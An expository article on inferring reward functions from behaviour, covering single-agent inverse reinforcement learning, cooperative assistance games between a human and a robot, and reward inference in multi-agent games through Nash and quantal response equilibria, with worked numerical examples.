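# Inferring rewards when several agents act at once and each is inferring the others' objectives

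## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Reward inference is the problem of using an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants. An agent is anything that chooses actions and prefers some outcomes to others, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. The rule that scores outcomes for an agent is called its reward function. In machine learning, reward inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, while IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

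Most of the theory concerns one agent acting alone while a passive observer watches. In traffic, bargaining and shared housework, several agents act at once, each has an objective that the others cannot see, and each adjusts its behaviour as it forms a view of the others. Whether reward inference still works in these settings depends on which single-agent assumptions they break.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover its cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed). Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to estimate people's utilities. Stuart Russell stated the machine-learning version in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for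 it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Some users of IRL want the reward function for its own sake. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a program that can use recorded car trajectories on motorway entry ramps to learn a typical driver's preferences about safety and speed when merging. Other users want to copy a skill. Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that for this purpose the reward function is the most portable description of a task, because a learner who has it can work out new behaviour when the environment changes.

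### Values and noisy choice

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the next state s′ follows with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function R attaches a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. From these one can compute the value of an action:

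Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards, and E is the average over possible next states. Inference uses Q because an action with a low immediate reward can still be the right one. For example, a driver who brakes to avoid a crash loses time.

An observer who assumed a perfect agent would have to discard a candidate reward the moment the agent took one action that was not the best under it. People make slips, so Ramachandran and Amir let better actions be more probable without making them certain:

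P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in the state. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. This noisy-choice rule is also known as Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice. It is still the usual assumption in the Bayesian branch of the field, where *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the standard model of an expert's actions.

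For example, a woman in an office building is heading for either the kitchen or the library, and an observer considers the two goals equally likely. At a fork, turning left is worth 1 more to her than turning right if she wants the kitchen, and 1 less if she wants the library. With β = 1, she turns left with probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 if she wants the kitchen and 0.27 if she wants the library. When she turns left, the observer uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior odds of the kitchen by the ratio of these probabilities, e ≈ 2.72, which raises the kitchen's probability to 0.73. Two more turns towards the kitchen, at forks with the same difference in value, raise the odds to e³ ≈ 20 to 1 and the probability to 0.95. If the observer had assumed β = 0.1, reaching that probability would have taken thirty turns.

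The observer needs a sensible β as well as a list of candidate rewards. If β is too high, the observer treats a slip as strong evidence, and if it is too low, the observer learns very little even from consistent behaviour. In realistic problems the candidates form a continuum and the calculation has no closed form, so Ramachandran and Amir randomly sampled reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of their samples was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm.

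Multiplying the evidence from three forks is valid only if the agent's policy is stationary, an assumption Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly. A stationary policy does not change over time or respond to earlier actions and observations. The assumption fails if the woman turns left because of something she noticed about the observer at the previous fork.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

An agent's behaviour never identifies a single reward function, however long it is observed. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The same is true of any constant reward. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) still use the zero reward as an example when they call the problem ill-posed in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*.

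The noisy-choice rule excludes the zero reward, since an agent with nothing to gain would choose at random and the woman in the office does not. But much of the ambiguity remains. Cao and colleagues calculate how much for a closely related version of the rule, in which the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, an observer who knows the policy and β exactly has 30 equations for 40 unknowns.

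The free numbers turn out to be the values V(s). Choose any values whatever, and exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

In the office, a single reward for reaching the kitchen produces the same walk as a series of instalments for getting closer to it with a matching deduction on arrival. This kind of rearrangement is called potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that only one other kind of change is invisible to an observer of noisy choices, in which reward moves between the possible outcomes of an action while its average stays the same. Observing a flawless agent leaves more ambiguity, because its behaviour shows only which action is best, while the frequency of a noisy agent's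 mistakes also shows by how much. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result to continuous states and actions, so the ambiguity is not confined to small examples.

The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct this set from several imperfect demonstrators. They limit how far each demonstrator can fall short of the optimum and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it, though uninformative constant rewards can remain.

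The ambiguity matters more for some uses than for others. Under the noisy-choice rule, any reward that fits the behaviour is good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, but this is not guaranteed in a changed one. Skalse and colleagues show that, wherever actions have different consequences from before, the inferred reward can imply almost anything, at least if rewards may depend on the state to which an action leads. Cao and colleagues use this sensitivity to reduce the ambiguity, showing that observing one agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. For a driver, other drivers are part of the environment, so a change in their habits is enough to make an inferred reward unreliable.

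All these results suppose that the agent really follows the assumed rule. Human demonstrations, as Skalse and colleagues concede, rarely fit it perfectly.

### Two cars at a junction

Two cars approach a junction without signals, and each driver can go or yield. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an influential model that treats this encounter as the game of Chicken. The payoffs below come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), with the moves renamed for the junction and the first driver's payoff written first.

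| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| First driver goes | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

A best response is an action that does as well as possible given what the others do. The first driver does better by yielding if the second goes (0.5 against 0), and by going if the second yields (1.5 against 1). In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no agent gains by changing its own alone. The junction has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other yields. In the third, each driver goes with probability one half, and they collide a quarter of the time. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the concept assumes each agent correctly predicts what the others will do. It does not explain how two strangers at a junction would arrive at that prediction.

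Quantal response extends noisy choice to games. Agents are more likely to choose better actions but not certain to, and an action's value depends on what the other agents are likely to do. In the equilibrium McKelvey and Palfrey defined in 1995, every agent chooses noisily and values its actions by taking account of the noise in everyone else's choices. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that with a single agent, this reduces to a familiar noisy-choice model from reinforcement learning. At the junction with β = 1, each driver goes half the time in the only quantal response equilibrium. Once β exceeds 4, there are also equilibria in which one driver goes more often than the other. In these equilibria at β = 10, one driver goes about 99% of the time and the other almost always yields.

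Real drivers make many small decisions in sequence, which can be modelled as a Markov game, a sequential decision problem in which the next state and every agent's reward depend on the actions of all agents. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) takes the two-player form with opposed interests from a 1994 paper by Littman, and uses the game's quantal response equilibrium to recover rewards from play.

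Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, model the junction as a sequential game of this kind. The state holds both cars' positions and speeds, and each action is an acceleration between −5 and 10 metres per second squared. The reward penalises hard acceleration lightly and collisions heavily. Each driver's reward function also depends on a private parameter θ. An aggressive driver (θ = 1) is less averse to getting close to the other car than a non-aggressive driver (θ = 5). The value of an acceleration depends on both drivers' parameters, because the other driver's θ affects how that driver will react. They put these values into the noisy-choice rule and apply Bayes' rule after every step, much as in the office building, except that each candidate is now a pair of parameters, one for each driver.

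What an observer can learn about a driver's reward from an action depends on what the driver expected the other car to do. For example, an ordinary driver might have the payoffs in the table above, while an aggressive one values both cars going at 0.8 instead of 0. An observer who assumes β = 1 and considers the two types equally likely sees a driver go. If that driver expected the other car to go too, an ordinary driver would have gone with probability 0.38 and an aggressive one with probability 0.57, so the probability that the driver is aggressive rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the driver expected the other car to yield, both types would have gone with probability 0.62, so the probability of aggression stays at 0.50.

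### Who is inferring, and who already knows

An outside observer infers the agents' rewards without taking part in the interaction. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, give the example of a city regulator who wants to improve traffic patterns but does not know how aggressive the drivers are. They note that existing methods usually assume the drivers know this about one another. That assumption fixes in advance the beliefs that the junction calculation depended on. The observer's presence does not complicate the inference, because the drivers neither know nor care that anyone is estimating their rewards.

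The inference problem changes when the learner acts alongside a partner who knows the objective. The best-studied case is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows. The human can now choose actions partly to teach the machine about the reward. There is still only one unknown reward, and information about it only has to pass from the human to the machine.

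In mutual inference, each agent infers the others' objectives while they interact. For example, two drivers who have never met may arrive at the junction, each sure of their own θ but unsure of the other's. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, write each driver's policy as a function of the state, the driver's own parameter and the driver's current estimate of the other's parameter. The policy changes as that estimate is updated after every observation, so it is no longer stationary, as Ramachandran and Amir required it to be. When the first driver brakes, that driver may be cautious, or may equally be an ordinary driver who has just concluded from the second driver's burst of speed a moment earlier that the second won't stop.

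## What the design for one learner and one partner relies on

Each driver at the junction lacks information that the other has, whereas in an assistance game only the robot lacks information. Methods built for a single decision-maker can solve an assistance game, but only under assumptions that do not hold for two strangers at a junction.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the assistance game as a Markov game between a human and a robot. It consists of:

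- a set of states S, and a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_R
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of the next state after both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible objective parameters
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount
- a prior P₀ over starting states and objective parameters, which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

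The game starts with a draw of the state and θ from the prior. θ stays fixed, and only the human sees it. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions at the same time and then see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total reward. The human is a player and can choose her actions in order to teach, whereas an earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated her as part of the environment.

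In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human acting alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas a human acting alone would do so only at θ = 0.5.

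Ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. The example proves that this can be a poor way to act when the robot is running IRL, so she has a reason to violate the assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot did better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after demonstrations that collected the most reward.

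### Reducing the game to one planner

Cooperative games with hidden information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have a long history of private observations and the other has to allow for every possible history. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, which the human receives at the start.

Imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives them instructions before each step. The robot's instruction is an action. The human's is a rule with an action for every possible θ, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". When the human acts, the coordinator knows the rule she followed and can apply Bayes' rule:

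b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, b, θ)

Here b is the belief, which assigns a probability to each θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see part of the state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has only |S| × |Θ| possible values. The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so they share the same belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and this belief.

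At every step, the coordinator chooses one of |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules for the human and one of the robot's actions. With four actions per player and six recipes, that makes 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384 possible instructions.

### What the human's knowledge saves

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the rules from the search. They let the planner consider whole plans for the robot. A plan σ fixes the robot's action now, a_R, and a further plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take. The human knows both s and θ, so once the plan is fixed, the exact value of each of her actions follows. The planner can therefore calculate what she will do instead of searching through what she might do. With rewards that depend on both actions, the value of a plan is:

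V_σ(s, θ) = max over a_H of { R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[V_v(a_H)(s′, θ)] }

The planner starts at the last step and works backwards, storing this value for every plan, state and θ. At each belief, the robot picks the plan with the highest average value over the possible θ. The number of options per step falls from |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| to |A_R| (from 16,384 to 4 in the example), and Malik and colleagues proved that this reduction loses no optimal policy. The method also works for a noisy human, with an average weighted by her choice probabilities replacing the maximum.

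In a cooking task where the robot does not know which recipe the human wants, the older method took 394.5 seconds with two ingredients and three recipes, and the newer method took 0.11 seconds. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the newer one solved the task with six in 0.31 seconds.

### The order of moves

In this update, the robot's current action is already settled when the human chooses hers, which is literally true if the robot moves first. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) assumes this order because people can often tell what a robot is about to do from the start of its movement.

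If both players move at once, the human has to predict a_R. The update stays the same if the robot's policy is a known function of the state and the belief, with no randomness, because her prediction is then always right. Otherwise she has to weigh each robot action by the probability p(a_R) that she gives it:

V(s, θ) = max over a_H of Σ p(a_R) { R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[V(s′, θ)] }

The sum runs over the robot's actions, and a single human action now has to do reasonably well against all of them. When the human's choices are noisy, a robot may select a plan because of how she will respond to it, and then do better by switching at the last moment while she still expects the original plan. She can safely rely on her prediction only if the robot has committed to its plan.

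If the human moves first, the robot sees a_H and updates its belief before it acts. Its action becomes a reply, ρ(a_H), and moves inside the maximum:

V(s, θ) = max over a_H of { R(s, a_H, ρ(a_H); θ) + γ E[V_v(a_H)(s′, θ)] }

When the human acts before the robot, she can influence what it does in the same step. In a game that lasts only one step, her action can teach the robot something useful only if she acts first. Two drivers who accelerate at the same moment can't use what they learn from each other until the next moment, when both have already moved.

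### Teaching a robot that expects to be taught

A human who wants to teach needs to know the robot's current belief, b. In general this leads to an endless regress, since she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on. Fisac and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that she can work out b, either by calculation or from the robot's behaviour. She then chooses noisily among her actions, and the value of each includes its effect on b. The robot uses the same choice probabilities to interpret what she does. Because her choices and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, the planner looks for a consistent pair, working backwards from the end of the game.

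In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, with four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the human and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's learning and the robot used ordinary IRL. One solution they found shows how the human can teach the robot. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting would be a waste if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have added tomatoes if she wanted soup.

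There is little evidence from real people. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 participants, who knew which of two virtual robots expected them to teach it. That robot was clearly more successful only in the hardest version of the task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred that robot.

### Five premises

**There is a single unknown reward parameter, θ**, whereas at the junction there are two. θ stays fixed and comes from a set specified in advance. If it changed during play, the robot would treat evidence about different objectives as evidence about the same one. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended, evolving preferences of people who use language-model assistants.

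The design relies on the human and the robot sharing a payoff. The human gains when the robot learns, so she has no reason to mislead it. Without a shared payoff, an agent can gain by deceiving another, and the coordinator no longer has a single total to maximise. The same difficulty arises when a robot serves several humans whose payoffs differ.

**One side is fully informed.** The human's best action follows from s, θ and the robot's plan. If the robot also had a private objective, she would have to act on a belief about it, and the shortcut that removes her decision rules from the search would no longer work.

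**The human can compute the robot's belief** because both players share a prior, see every action and interpret actions by the same rule. Otherwise she could not tell what the robot would learn from her action, and the regress of beliefs about beliefs would return. A driver at the junction cannot compute the other driver's estimate, because it depends partly on how the other driver expected to be treated, and that driver's private θ affects this expectation.

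The design relies on a known order of moves and an agreed convention for interpreting signals. The robot has to know whether the human had seen its action when she chose hers, or it will assign the wrong probabilities to her choices. To show why the convention matters, Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. The pair can agree that each button means its own colour or that it means the other colour, but if the human follows one convention and the robot the other, they fail every time. The coordinator settles such questions before play begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a human to follow an agreed policy, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at one.

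### When the learner commits first

A learner can also gain information about the human's reward by committing to a policy. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study repeated episodes in which the learner announces a policy, the human responds with her own, and both then act in the same environment. The learner's policy is part of the environment the human faces, so announcing a different policy changes that environment. This change reduces the ambiguity about her reward, as in Cao and colleagues' result, but here the learner chooses the environments.

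If the learner's policies can produce any transition probabilities, and the human responds optimally, a single well-chosen policy reveals the reward up to its scale and an added constant. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the condition on the learner's influence very strong, and their algorithm does not require it. Each response rules out the rewards under which it would not have been optimal. The learner picks one of the remaining rewards at random, announces a policy that would be best for that reward, and observes the next response. The average loss compared with the best policy goes to zero if the human's response can also expose any reward that would lead to bad cooperation.

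The experiments used a grid of locked rooms, where the human steers a cart towards three rewards and the learner, which cannot see the rewards, unlocks two doors at each step. After a few episodes, the learner did much better than one that had seen the human's response to only one policy. When the human's actions were noisy, the learner learned more from watching her in new mazes than from watching her again in the same one.

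The human in this model responds to the learner's announced policy, so she never has to guess what the learner will do. She doesn't try to teach it. The case where she sees only the learner's actions, which is closer to the junction, is left for future work.

### Where the two-agent design stands

Even with the faster update, the robot must plan over beliefs, which is too slow when someone is waiting for help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which one round of reasoning about each other is enough. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and the robot gives that a probability of 0.2.

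A robot using ordinary IRL sees her place a block at the side. A human who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. The probability that she wants the wide shape therefore rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, and the robot puts its block on top. If she had started on top, it would have put its block at the side. Either way, they build the tall shape. If the initial probability is below 1/3, she cannot prevent this, however rational the robot takes her to be.

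The proposed method, pragmatic-pedagogic best response, goes one level further:

1. Model a human who acts as if alone.
2. Model a slightly noisy robot that interprets her actions on that assumption.
3. Work out what a human would do if she anticipated that robot.
4. Interpret the real human's action as the choice of the human in step 3.

A human who wants the tall shape does better by starting on top, because the robot in step 2 is then surer of what she wants and less likely to misplace its block. Only a human who wants the wide shape starts at the side, so if she places a block there, the robot can immediately conclude that this is her goal.

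Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, in the limit of perfect rationality, the result is optimal for the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human and robot actions. For initial probabilities below 1/3, the advantage of the right signal shrinks exponentially as the robot in step 2 becomes less noisy, so the human must be correspondingly more precise to keep her signal clear. The only test so far is the block example.

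For larger problems, researchers fix a model of the human in advance, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had used fewer than 20. The assistant helps build a house whose design only the human can see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

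An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Even its best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to compare possible futures. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. With its help, the simulated human used 158 building actions instead of the 200 it used alone, and together they finished more of the house.

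Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an assistant on real people. It had been trained with a human model that combined search with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a participant broke one misplaced block, the assistant removed others like it.

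*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reduction to language-model assistants. The user speaks first and the two take turns. Existing solvers cannot handle goals in ordinary language, so the assistant lists possible intentions, simulates the user's answers and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model.

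Fixing the human model sidesteps the question of how two players who both learn could come to cooperate. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this case. In each of T rounds the human sees a new preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. The assistant also sees the reward afterwards, so it has more to learn from than her behaviour. They measure performance by assistance regret:

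regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward obtained)

With α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). Average regret per round therefore goes to zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of the best possible reward. The human follows a joint plan that she seldom changes, and the assistant runs a learning algorithm that can keep up with occasional changes. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes, the bound on regret falls to roughly T^(1/2).

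The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of the planning problem itself. Suppose the human's action only sends one of k signals, and each of the assistant's actions satisfies a set of preferences. Choosing the best response to each signal then means choosing k sets that together cover as many preferences as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the best coverage is NP-hard. An efficient learner with a better factor would also beat this limit, which is impossible unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

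These guarantees hold when preferences change between rounds, but not when they change in response to play. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, there are games with three preferences and two signals in which any pair of learners falls short of the full optimum by at least T/6. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case in which the assistant also has private information.

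## What simultaneous play reveals about each agent's reward

An observer watching one agent act alone can assume that it acts optimally and look for a reward function that makes its actions optimal. But when two drivers meet at a junction, the best action for each depends on what the other does, so "this driver acts optimally" has no definite meaning until the observer adds an assumption about the other driver.

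Game theorists call such an assumption a solution concept, meaning a rule for which combinations of policies count as reasonable play. Examples include Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. The choice of concept affects what an observer can infer. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction every day, and each goes on half the days while the other yields. Drivers who obey a traffic light could produce this pattern, but drivers who randomise independently could not, because they would sometimes collide. In their usual form, these concepts also assume that the agents know one another's rewards, which strangers at a junction do not.

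### A reward that shows in someone else's behaviour

Two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails at the same moment. Row gets x if both play heads, 1 if both play tails and nothing otherwise. Column gets 1 if the choices differ. The observer knows everything about the game except x. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | x, 0 | 0, 1 |
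| Row plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because one of the players would always want to switch. Both players must randomise, and in a Nash equilibrium a player randomises only between equally good actions. Let p be the probability that Row plays heads and q the probability that Column does:

- Column gets 1 − p on average from heads and p from tails. These are equal when p = 1/2.
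- Row gets xq on average from heads and 1 − q from tails. These are equal when q = 1/(1 + x).

Row therefore plays heads half the time whatever the value of x, the prize for matching on heads. Column plays heads less often as x rises, with probability 0.5 if x = 1 and 0.2 if x = 4.

Suppose the observer ignores each player's opponent and explains the player's choices only by that player's own tastes. With x = 4, Row plays heads half the time, so the observer concludes that Row likes heads and tails equally. Column plays tails 80% of the time. Under the single-agent noisy-choice rule with β = 1, this would mean that Column values tails about 1.39 more than heads. In fact Column has no preference between them, and mostly plays tails because Row has so much to gain from matching on heads. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*,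 warn of the same error in social life, where the same act can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate somebody else.

The correct inference uses both players' behaviour. Since Row is willing to randomise, heads and tails must give Row the same expected payoff against an opponent who plays heads 20% of the time. So 0.2x = 0.8, and x = 4. The observer can solve for x only because Row's other three payoffs are known. If all four were unknown, the observer would have one equation for four unknowns.

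In a quantal response equilibrium, Row plays an action more often when it is worth more, so x affects Row's own behaviour too:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(1 + x)q − 1]))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[1 − 2p]))

Solving the two equations together gives these probabilities of playing heads:

| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, any β | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x = 4, β = 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| x = 4, β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
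| x = 4, Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.20 |

As the players become more reliable, Row's behaviour depends less on x, and in the limit only Column's behaviour depends on it. At any finite β, an observer who knows β can solve p's equation for x. But if the players have β = 1 and the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, Column's 39% implies that x is about 1.6 when it is really 4. The observer could at least notice the error from Row's 72%, since no value of x makes Row play heads that often in a Nash equilibrium.

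### Every reward that fits

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the feasible reward set to Markov games with any number of agents. Suppose the observed policies π₁, …, πₙ form a Nash equilibrium. The feasible set contains every combination of reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ under which no agent could do better, in any state, by changing its own policy:

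V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(s; π′_i, π_−i) for every agent i, state s and alternative policy π′_i

Here π_−i stands for the policies of all the other agents, and V_i is agent i's expected total reward from state s onwards.

The set is never empty. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that constant payoffs, like a constant reward for a lone agent, are consistent with any behaviour. They exclude such solutions by restricting the search to a family of payoff functions with an unknown parameter θ, as the heads-and-tails game does with x. For each candidate θ, they add up what the agents could gain by deviating one at a time:

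gain(θ) = Σ max over π′_i of { u_i(π′_i, π_−i; θ) − u_i(π_i, π_−i; θ) }

The sum runs over the agents, and u_i is agent i's expected payoff. The feasible parameters are exactly those with a total gain of zero. In the heads-and-tails game, suppose Row plays heads half the time and Column plays heads 20% of the time. For a candidate x, Row could gain 0.1 × |x − 4| by switching to the better action and Column could gain nothing, so the total is zero only when x = 4.

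Goktas and colleagues find such a θ with two opposing searches, one adjusting θ to reduce the gain from deviating and the other adjusting the deviations to increase it. This takes polynomial time if each agent's gain from deviating is a convex function of θ, as it is when payoffs are linear in θ. The problem is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs, which is thought to be intractable in general, because the policies are already known and only θ has to be found. The result holds for any number of players and extends to Markov games with finitely many states and actions, given a simulator that also supplies gradients. For Markov games, the bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the largest gain still allowed, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 1,024.

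Goktas and colleagues don't promise to find the true θ, which would require every equilibrium to correspond to a single parameter value, a condition they call highly restrictive. The heads-and-tails game meets this condition, but the junction does not. If the first driver always goes and the second always yields, the second driver's behaviour implies that a collision is worth no more to that driver than the 0.5 from yielding. The first driver's behaviour doesn't show how that driver values a collision, because the equilibrium condition compares going with yielding only while the other car yields.

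The same gap appears whenever the agents' policies are deterministic. The equilibrium condition restricts an agent's reward only for joint actions in which all the others take their equilibrium actions. With four actions per agent, that is 4 of the 16 joint actions in each state for two agents, and 4 of 64 for three.

Freihaut and Ramponi use a stag hunt to show that rewards consistent with one observed equilibrium can change the game's other equilibria. Two hunters each choose stag or hare, and each does best by matching the other, so the game has a stag equilibrium and a hare equilibrium. Suppose an observer sees both hunt stag. One feasible set of payoffs makes stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, which removes the hare equilibrium. Another creates equilibria, absent from the real game, in which one hunter chooses stag and the other hare. A lone agent's feasible rewards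 can also be uninformative, but its optimal policies all have the same value, whereas a game's equilibria can have very different values. Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game, but the observer has seen only one, and computing even one is intractable in general.

A method that returns a single reward must pick one from the feasible set. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recordings of social behaviour, therefore looks for a representative reward and does not claim to recover the true one.

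### What noisy choices add

If two agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, the frequencies of their mistakes carry extra information, as they do for a single agent. Freihaut and Ramponi derive the counterpart of Cao and colleagues' formula. For agent 1's action a, with agent 2's action b drawn from its policy π₂:

average over b of R₁(s, a, b) = (1/β) log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ E[V₁(s′)]

The right-hand side is the same as for an agent acting alone, but the left-hand side is now an average over what the other agent does. An observer can therefore treat the other agent as part of the environment while its policy stays fixed, but this gives only the average reward under that policy. If Column plays heads 39% of the time and x = 4, heads is worth 1.56 to Row on average. An observer who knows only this average cannot tell what heads would be worth if Column played it 60% of the time.

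The number of unknowns also grows. If a second agent with 4 actions joins the single-agent problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the first agent has an unknown reward for each state and pair of actions, which makes 160 unknowns instead of 40. The first agent's policy still gives 30 equations.

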